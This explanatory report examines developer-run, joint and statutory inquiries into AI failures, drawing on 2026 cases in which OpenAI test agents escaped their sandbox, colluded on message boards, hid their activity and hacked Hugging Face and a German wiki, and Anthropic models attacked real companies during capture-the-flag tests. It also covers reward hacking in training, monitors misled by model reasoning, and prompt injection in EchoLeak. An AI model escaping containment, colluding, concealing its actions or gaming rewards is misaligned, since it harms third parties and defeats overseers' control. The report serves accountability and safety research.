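# Who should investigate serious failures of deployed AI systems: the developer alone or a joint team

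## What an inquiry into an AI failure has to establish, and who can run it

An AI incident inquiry investigates harm that an AI system caused or allegedly caused. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for investigating accidents. The equivalents for AI are young, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, judged some of them underdeveloped. For example, European rules were about to require a "root cause analysis" without describing how to conduct one. The company that built a system usually holds nearly all the evidence about its behaviour, and it also has the most to lose from the findings. It can investigate alone or involve outsiders, or a public body with legal powers can take the lead. The choice affects what the inquiry can find out and who has reason to believe it.

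### Agents, transcripts and test environments

The most closely studied incidents so far involve agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result, picks the next command, and may continue for hours or days. Ordinary software known as scaffolding passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser and returns the output. Scaffolding can cause failures by itself. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that might leave a bug in place because it never received the full error message.

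A transcript is the stored record of what a model was given, what it wrote and what actions it took. It is the closest thing an investigator has to a flight recorder. It often includes the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent set out in its chain of thought a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But a chain of thought may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called reading it "a useful but imperfect tool" in its September 2026 assessment of its own incidents.

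Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including flattery or shortcuts if they score well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was already in public use, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the fault. The root cause of a failure is the condition in training, deployment or management without which it would not have happened. The GPT-4o case suggests that a root cause can be hard to identify even for a developer with all the records.

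Before release, developers test agents in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, where an agent can attempt dangerous things without hurting anyone. The isolation is seldom total. Agents need software packages to do their work, so OpenAI let its test agents install them through Artifactory, a program that fetched packages from outside and kept copies. Developers also switch off some safeguards for these tests, such as the classifiers that detect and block hacking attempts, to measure the most a model can do.

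### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. From July 8 some of them exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that August that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6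 Sol, which the public can use.

Anthropic has reported four cases. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts ruled out internet access, but an outside firm had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration in them left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases and names the firm, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into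 outside systems after failing to abort its task. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, but in that one the model was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What people need to know, and which people

Every inquiry has to establish what happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employs two of the three outside investigators in the OpenAI case. On July 28, 2026, it published a proposal for how outsiders might investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should find out which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded with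 one another.

An inquiry also has to establish how far the damage spread. This is the urgent question for affected parties, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that the failure harmed, because they have passwords to replace and perhaps customers to warn. They may not know that they have a problem. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations described in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement after a week, adding four accounts on four other services to the list of things its agents had entered. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner, which is a good reason not to make victims wait for the complete explanation.

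Engineers need to know why the model acted as it did. A harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, in the sense of knowingly acting against its developer's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. By contrast, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational error in July, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. An early conclusion that a model is or is not misaligned therefore deserves little trust.

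Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of a failure into system factors (how the developer trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available to the agent) and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out). In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Suppose an agent reads such a page and sends private data to a stranger. The developer may have filtered inputs poorly, the page contained hostile text, and the model treated that text as an order. Each of these causes suggests a different repair. The developer can improve the filter, while the business that runs the agent might block the site.

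Regulators and courts care most about why the safeguards failed and who is responsible, which are questions about people and companies. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) sets out the state's position that developers must make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, in testing or in service, and can face legal liability if they fail. Alabama's attorney general is asking whether OpenAI's lack of oversight broke consumer protection law, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Neither question necessarily depends on a model's motives. A company might be at fault for leaving a network connection open whatever the agent behind it was trying to do. An inquiry could therefore satisfy a court while engineers learn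 very little from it, or the reverse.

Legislators and the public also want an account of the company's conduct. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A commentary in Tech Policy Press singled out the days between Hugging Face repelling the intruders and OpenAI noticing the activity in its own systems. An inquiry would need staff messages, alert logs and interviews to establish what happened at OpenAI during those days, because studying the agents' reasoning would not reveal it.

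All these groups have an interest in whether the fix will work. This is probably the hardest thing to establish, because it depends on identifying the cause correctly. Closing the internet connection in Anthropic's test environment would have prevented its four incidents, as the company believes, but it would not have changed the models' propensity, meaning how likely they are to behave the same way in other situations of that kind. METR therefore wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. Checking this means running the models again in similar situations and, ideally, searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour.

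### Three designs and a hybrid

In a developer-run inquiry, the company that built the system investigates the failure, with or without hired advisers, and publishes the result itself. OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's two reports are examples. The investigators are company staff who can, in principle, reach everything, including transcripts, the model, training records and the colleagues who made the decisions, which is more access than any other design starts with. But outsiders see only what the company publishes, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

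In a joint inquiry, outside investigators work with the developer's consent, data and staff and publish their own report. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked this way at OpenAI's offices for six days. The developer keeps the evidence, and the investigators examine what it agrees to show them. The two sides also agree on which questions, dates and systems the investigators may examine. A joint inquiry allows people who do not work for the company to read the raw record. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an inquiry into its own four cases.

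A statutory inquiry is an investigation by a public body with the legal power to demand records and testimony. The developer still holds the evidence at the outset but may no longer choose what to hand over. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can issue subpoenas and hire outside experts. The United States has no equivalent body for AI. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in September 2026 that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the facts of the OpenAI incident (reported in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

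Law enforcement agencies are also investigating, and they can compel a company to hand over documents that it would not show to investigators it had invited in. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California had done so by October 1, when Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reported an industry-wide probe by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Delaware had opened its own probe by early November, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. But these agencies' job is to determine whether someone broke the law, which is a narrower question than why a model attacked a third party's servers.

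Developers also hire security firms or law firms to take part in inquiries that the developers still run. OpenAI retained outside counsel and experts to assist counsel, including the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. A specialist firm can catch technical mistakes and lend its reputation to the result. But it still works for the developer, and OpenAI issued the report under its own name, so this counts as a developer-run inquiry. Hiring lawyers may also allow the company to claim legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from opponents in court.

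None of the three designs puts all the evidence in one place, because some of it never belonged to the developer. Hugging Face had its own server logs and reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions from its side of the attack. It published its own post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). Irregular is also investigating. An inquiry that excludes such parties has only part of the record, even if the developer cooperates fully.

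### When a product fails in a customer's hands

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases both arose in testing, although some of the models involved were also in public use. They matter here because they have produced the best documented inquiries into AI failures to date. OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team each published an account of the same attack, and the outside team received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse, after saying it would lightly redact it.

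A failure during testing is in some ways easier to investigate than one in a commercial product. OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the machines and kept the logs, and its agents' instructions contained no customer secrets. A deployed agent works on other people's data, so its transcripts may contain a patient's questions or a firm's contracts. A developer that gives those transcripts to outsiders exposes people who never agreed to it. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest including redacted logs in routine incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request.

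The records are also scattered. One company may have trained the model while a second, the deployer, built the product around it and wrote its standing instructions. The user decided which accounts and files the agent could open, and may be the only one who knows. Some records will no longer exist, and a failure that comes to light after two months may leave no transcript. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

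EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that security researchers reported in 2025, illustrates how much information outsiders have to work with. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe the attack but omit the transcripts, the model's reasoning and the design of the defences. When Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure from public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

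## Opening an inquiry: discovery, reporting duties and the first days

OpenAI staff saw early signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced a break-in. On May 12, 2026, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

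### Seven weeks of warnings

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and on July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. But according to OpenAI, the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access.

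Staff apparently treated these events as server faults, and they repaired the server. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why nobody opened a wider inquiry.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It discovered its role only after a July 19 alert about a separate attack by agents on its internal systems. Following up on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21, about a week after the attack ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent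 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this delay as evidence of inadequate monitoring. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing records, which is a good argument for bringing affected parties into an inquiry on its first day.

OpenAI believes that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but alerts had already gone off in June and early July, and people decided the alerts did not justify stopping for long. It seems more relevant that staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

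### The German wiki

On September 4, Reuters reported an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, into another message board, where they traded ways to cheat on tests, get around restrictions and hide what they were doing. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

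Independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity also stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story appeared.

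Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. Four said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The public record is not enough to determine whether the lawyers discouraged an investigation. But OpenAI did not say in its first public statement when it had learned of the wiki activity, a date it could easily supply.

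In that statement, on September 5, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*). It later said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Neither reason helps the moderator who had to delete the pages. The first is also disputed, since Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt and OpenAI disagreed.

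Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites where agents had gathered. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software package registry, in May. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the registry but could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to its servers. The consultant Alex Januschewsky points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026) that this news, too, came from the site's operator.

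Outsiders do not reliably detect failures either. They found the wiki because its pages were public. Even the victims can miss less visible intrusions, like those in Anthropic's cases, and if the developer does not look for them, probably nobody will find them.

### Who decides to investigate

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI set out its procedure on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators determine what happened, what remains unknown, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public.

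Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more technical work within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed date. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). So the deadlines apply to the incidents least likely to have hurt anyone. Complex inquiries need time, but OpenAI could still commit to announcing within days that one has begun.

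The framework is better than having no procedure. It gives engineers somewhere to take concerns, and OpenAI released six reports with it. But the oldest incident in those reports dated from October 2025, and OpenAI employees still decide what to disclose.

### What the law requires

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The European and American duties differ in whom they cover and how quickly a company must report.

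| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Doubtful, because the EU is phasing in the rules for high-risk systems |
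| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

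Nolan cites Article 55 for reporting deadlines of 15 days, and two days for the worst cases. But the wording of the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* contains no number of days. The figures come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. The code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

All these periods start when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. That date is hard to determine when one team knows and the managers do not. If OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack on July 20, it acted promptly. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before disclosing them publicly (CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*). Nobody outside OpenAI can work out when a deadline would have expired for the wiki incident.

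It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. Nolan writes that the Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about it. But the spokesman quoted by EFE confirmed only "an incident report" from OpenAI and declined to say when it had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki or RubyGems incidents. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, because it is later and distinguishes the three cases. The spokesman may have been talking about the Hugging Face report.

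Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "serious". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, qualifying outcomes include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the definition covers only risks that have materialised. An agent that escapes its sandbox and is caught before it does damage would therefore seem to fall outside the duty, although engineers could learn a lot from it.

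### Whether testing incidents count

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems already placed on the market. These limits could matter a great deal, because most of the incidents described so far arose in training or testing. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If all the agents in that attack had run the unreleased research model and none had run GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been much the same.

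SB 53's reporting duty also covers unreleased models, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The Hugging Face agents tampered with records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could at least argue that the fourth category applies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

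Article 73 has a different weakness when many agents act together. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft guidelines assume an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite German fuel prices, which rose as sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to one another without explicit coordination. The individual providers in that market might have had no incident to report.

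### Keeping the system as it was

These laws mostly leave the investigation to the company, and a notification does not automatically bring in an outside investigator. Once the provider has reported, Article 73 requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. Article 55 requires a report of relevant information and possible corrective measures. The Commission can ask for more, and by September 1 it had used its new powers to send formal requests for information to over 30 AI providers.

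Article 73 does contain one rule to protect later inquiries. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it need not wait for their permission. Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. If the provider retrains the model and rewrites its instructions to see what helps, and keeps no copy of the original, no one can run the faulty version again. The rule applies to high-risk systems, and Article 55 has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

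Containing an incident can destroy evidence. In July OpenAI wiped machines that agents had compromised, reinstalled the machines' software, and began rebuilding the affected cluster. Leaving agents in control of those machines to help investigators would have been reckless, but wiping a machine destroys anything that responders have not copied. OpenAI can still run the research model because it moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage. A sensible rule for the first days would let a company cut off a system's access immediately but require it to copy the system before repairing it.

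### Should reporting be compulsory?

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best argument for compulsory reporting. Outsiders were the first to speak publicly about the wiki, RubyGems and the activity on Wikimedia's sites. Representative Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because they attract criticism that quieter competitors avoid.

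A duty to report could apply whenever an agent acts on someone else's system without permission, with one report for each episode however many agents took part. Requiring a report every time a model cheats or breaks instructions would be useless, because this happens so often in training that regulators could be overwhelmed. The narrower rule would have covered the wiki case without requiring 3,103 reports. It would also cover some trivial cases, such as an agent uploading a harmless file to a public website, but these could be reported on a short form.

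A report might also tell attackers about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. That is a reason to delay publishing technical details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw privately on July 6. Confidential reports can leak, so a regulator that collects them needs good security. Companies may also worry that a report will look like a confession, but the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

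The burden on small firms is a stronger objection to Article 73 than to the other laws. Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at developers of very large models, who can afford the staff. A small company that built its high-risk system on another company's model may have no access to the training records, and fifteen days is not long to find out why such a system failed. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, which makes the deadline manageable, but the company will still need the model's developer to help complete it.

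## When the developer investigates itself

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a developer-run inquiry, and it matters most to the victims. Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations it could reach on July 27 and published a report on July 30. At the end of August, it was still planning a joint inquiry with METR.

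### The case for leaving it to the company

A developer also knows where to look. OpenAI could compare the July attack with earlier attempts at the same test, and found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This is good evidence that agents looked for other routes when a task seemed impossible. Removing broken tasks would therefore be an easy precaution.

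Some findings depend on staff remembering a decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company chose it. In September Anthropic said that dropping the exercises was a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. An outsider reading transcripts of the attack would have had no reason to suspect that another version existed.

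The company can also act on what it learns. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, a step that an invited investigator could only have recommended.

Software engineers would add that staff may speak more candidly in an internal review. Many firms hold a "blameless postmortem" after a failure, in which staff describe what they did without fear of punishment and look for the conditions that made the mistake easy. An engineer who expects to be fired over a wrong network setting has a reason to keep quiet about it, and may be even more guarded with an outsider writing a public report. Anthropic invoked this practice in July, when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had built the test environments. Withholding blame makes sense for individual employees but is less suitable for the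 company as a whole, because outsiders have good reason to ask whether its managers accepted too much risk.

### The case against

A developer that investigates itself chooses the question, selects the evidence and writes the conclusion, so it can mislead people without making a false statement. OpenAI's technical report explains at length how the agents got out and what they did, but OpenAI left its handling of misalignment incidents in training and testing to a separate review. The report records that on-call staff let the test continue in June but gives no reason for their advice. The METR and Redwood team did not address these omissions because OpenAI's investigation process was outside its scope, according to a METR summary reposted by beSpacific (2026).

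The company also decides whether to look for failures at all. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mostly on public reporting, that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

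### Anthropic's first diagnosis

The July report covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the scaffolding around the model). It reasoned that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so the models mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, which the company cited as one reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic also listed the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, a comparison that is unusual in an incident report but natural for a competitor to make.

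To its credit, Anthropic included enough evidence in its report for a careful reader to doubt the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated.

Outside commentators nevertheless focused on the safeguards. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many in the field would see the lapse as sloppy. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET called it a "clear design fault" and wanted scrutiny of the permissions people give AI. Both reactions were reasonable given what was public at the time. Anthropic had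 not yet released a transcript, so commentators could do little to check its account of the models' behaviour.

### The missed transcripts and the reversal

In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the July search had missed. The set contained the fourth incident, from January, whereas the July report had put the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

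The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but a model that reviews another model's reasoning can evidently be misled by it. Anthropic also tested a separate monitor built on a Claude model and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the attacking model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. The large search did catch that attack, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the 9.2 million reviews.

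Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. On August 31 it wrote that the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as an operational failure, and on September 9 it withdrew its July position. It now held that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless in pursuit of their task. It based this partly on resampling, which meant rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts, often with the evidence changed. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its hopeful example had been a model that stopped of its own accord, but when researchers reran that model, it usually went on attacking.

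Anthropic also later reported more damage than it had at first. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the model had deleted a user account and retrieved users' chat histories. Anthropic may have told the victim this privately much earlier, but the public had only the milder account of the worst intrusion for six weeks.

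### Self-correction, or an outsider at the door?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it went looking for the break-ins although no victim had complained and no journalist had exposed them. It kept investigating after publishing a reassuring answer, then replaced that answer with a more damaging one. A firm concerned only with its reputation would probably have stopped in July. Anthropic also disclosed the story of the two versions of Mythos 5, which it could easily have kept to itself. METR had published no findings on the incidents by then.

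However, the missed transcripts turned up because METR was going to read them. Anthropic had mentioned its talks with METR in the July report, so its staff knew throughout August that outsiders might check their work. An incident reported on August 4 by another outsider, the UK AI Security Institute, had also complicated the original explanation. Mythos 5 had internet access by design in that incident, so a false statement that there was none could hardly explain what it did. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged this behaviour severe too, and describes the model using fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

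The second reading is clearly right for the fourth incident, according to Anthropic's own account of how it found the transcripts. It is harder to tell what caused the change of diagnosis, because the company's researchers did the experiments and might have reached the same view without outside scrutiny. Either way, the prospect of an outside reader seems to have improved the developer's work before that reader had published anything. A company could easily get this benefit after any serious incident by promising at the start to show outsiders the records.

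Outsiders could check a small part of the story. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reports that a researcher known as Boyd correctly identified the malicious package as "mlflow-ui", apparently about a month before he mentioned it in an online group on September 6. Software registries leave public traces, so an outsider could establish that the package had existed, but not why Mythos 5 had published it.

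### What OpenAI's 37 pages established

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is strongest on the mechanics of the attack. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. It dated the first file that an agent left in Artifactory to April 20, about three weeks before the first note on the message board. It also described attacks on its own systems that did not contribute to the break-in and that Hugging Face could not have known about.

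An outsider could not have written the section on training without OpenAI's records. The company reviewed millions of stored runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the models involved. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a high score, so training reinforced the behaviour. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

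CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. OpenAI did not specify which findings CrowdStrike had validated, so a reader cannot tell whether the firm examined the statement that customer data was unaffected or mainly confirmed the timeline. OpenAI also put the investigation through its internal safety governance, which includes a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It wrote that the METR and Redwood team's work had informed its analysis.

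### What OpenAI left out

Forlini noticed that the report omits the prompt that OpenAI gave its agents. It also contains no code and none of the real messages that staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. It replaces those messages with one made-up message of the kind the agents wrote. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its servers.

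The prompt is probably the most serious omission. Without it, nobody can tell whether the agents disobeyed an instruction or OpenAI never gave them one. Anthropic concluded from its own cases that developers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" in the prompt, and not merely that it has no access. OpenAI's preliminary tests also suggest that instructions matter a great deal. The models' propensity to attack systems outside the task could fall by more than 99% when they ran with the standing instructions and scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the simpler instructions OpenAI uses in research. Publishing those simpler instructions would have done OpenAI little harm, since they are unlikely to contain anything useful to an attacker.

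OpenAI also chose which training data to show. Its chart shows agents probing their surroundings more often over "some part of training" in one run that contributed to the research model. That increase may well be typical of the whole run, but only OpenAI can confirm this.

The wording of OpenAI's August report also deserves some suspicion. OpenAI described the attack as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Ten days later it confirmed the German wiki incident. The full combination may still have been rare, but it was evidently less rare for agents to organise themselves on other people's websites, which readers of the report had no way to know.

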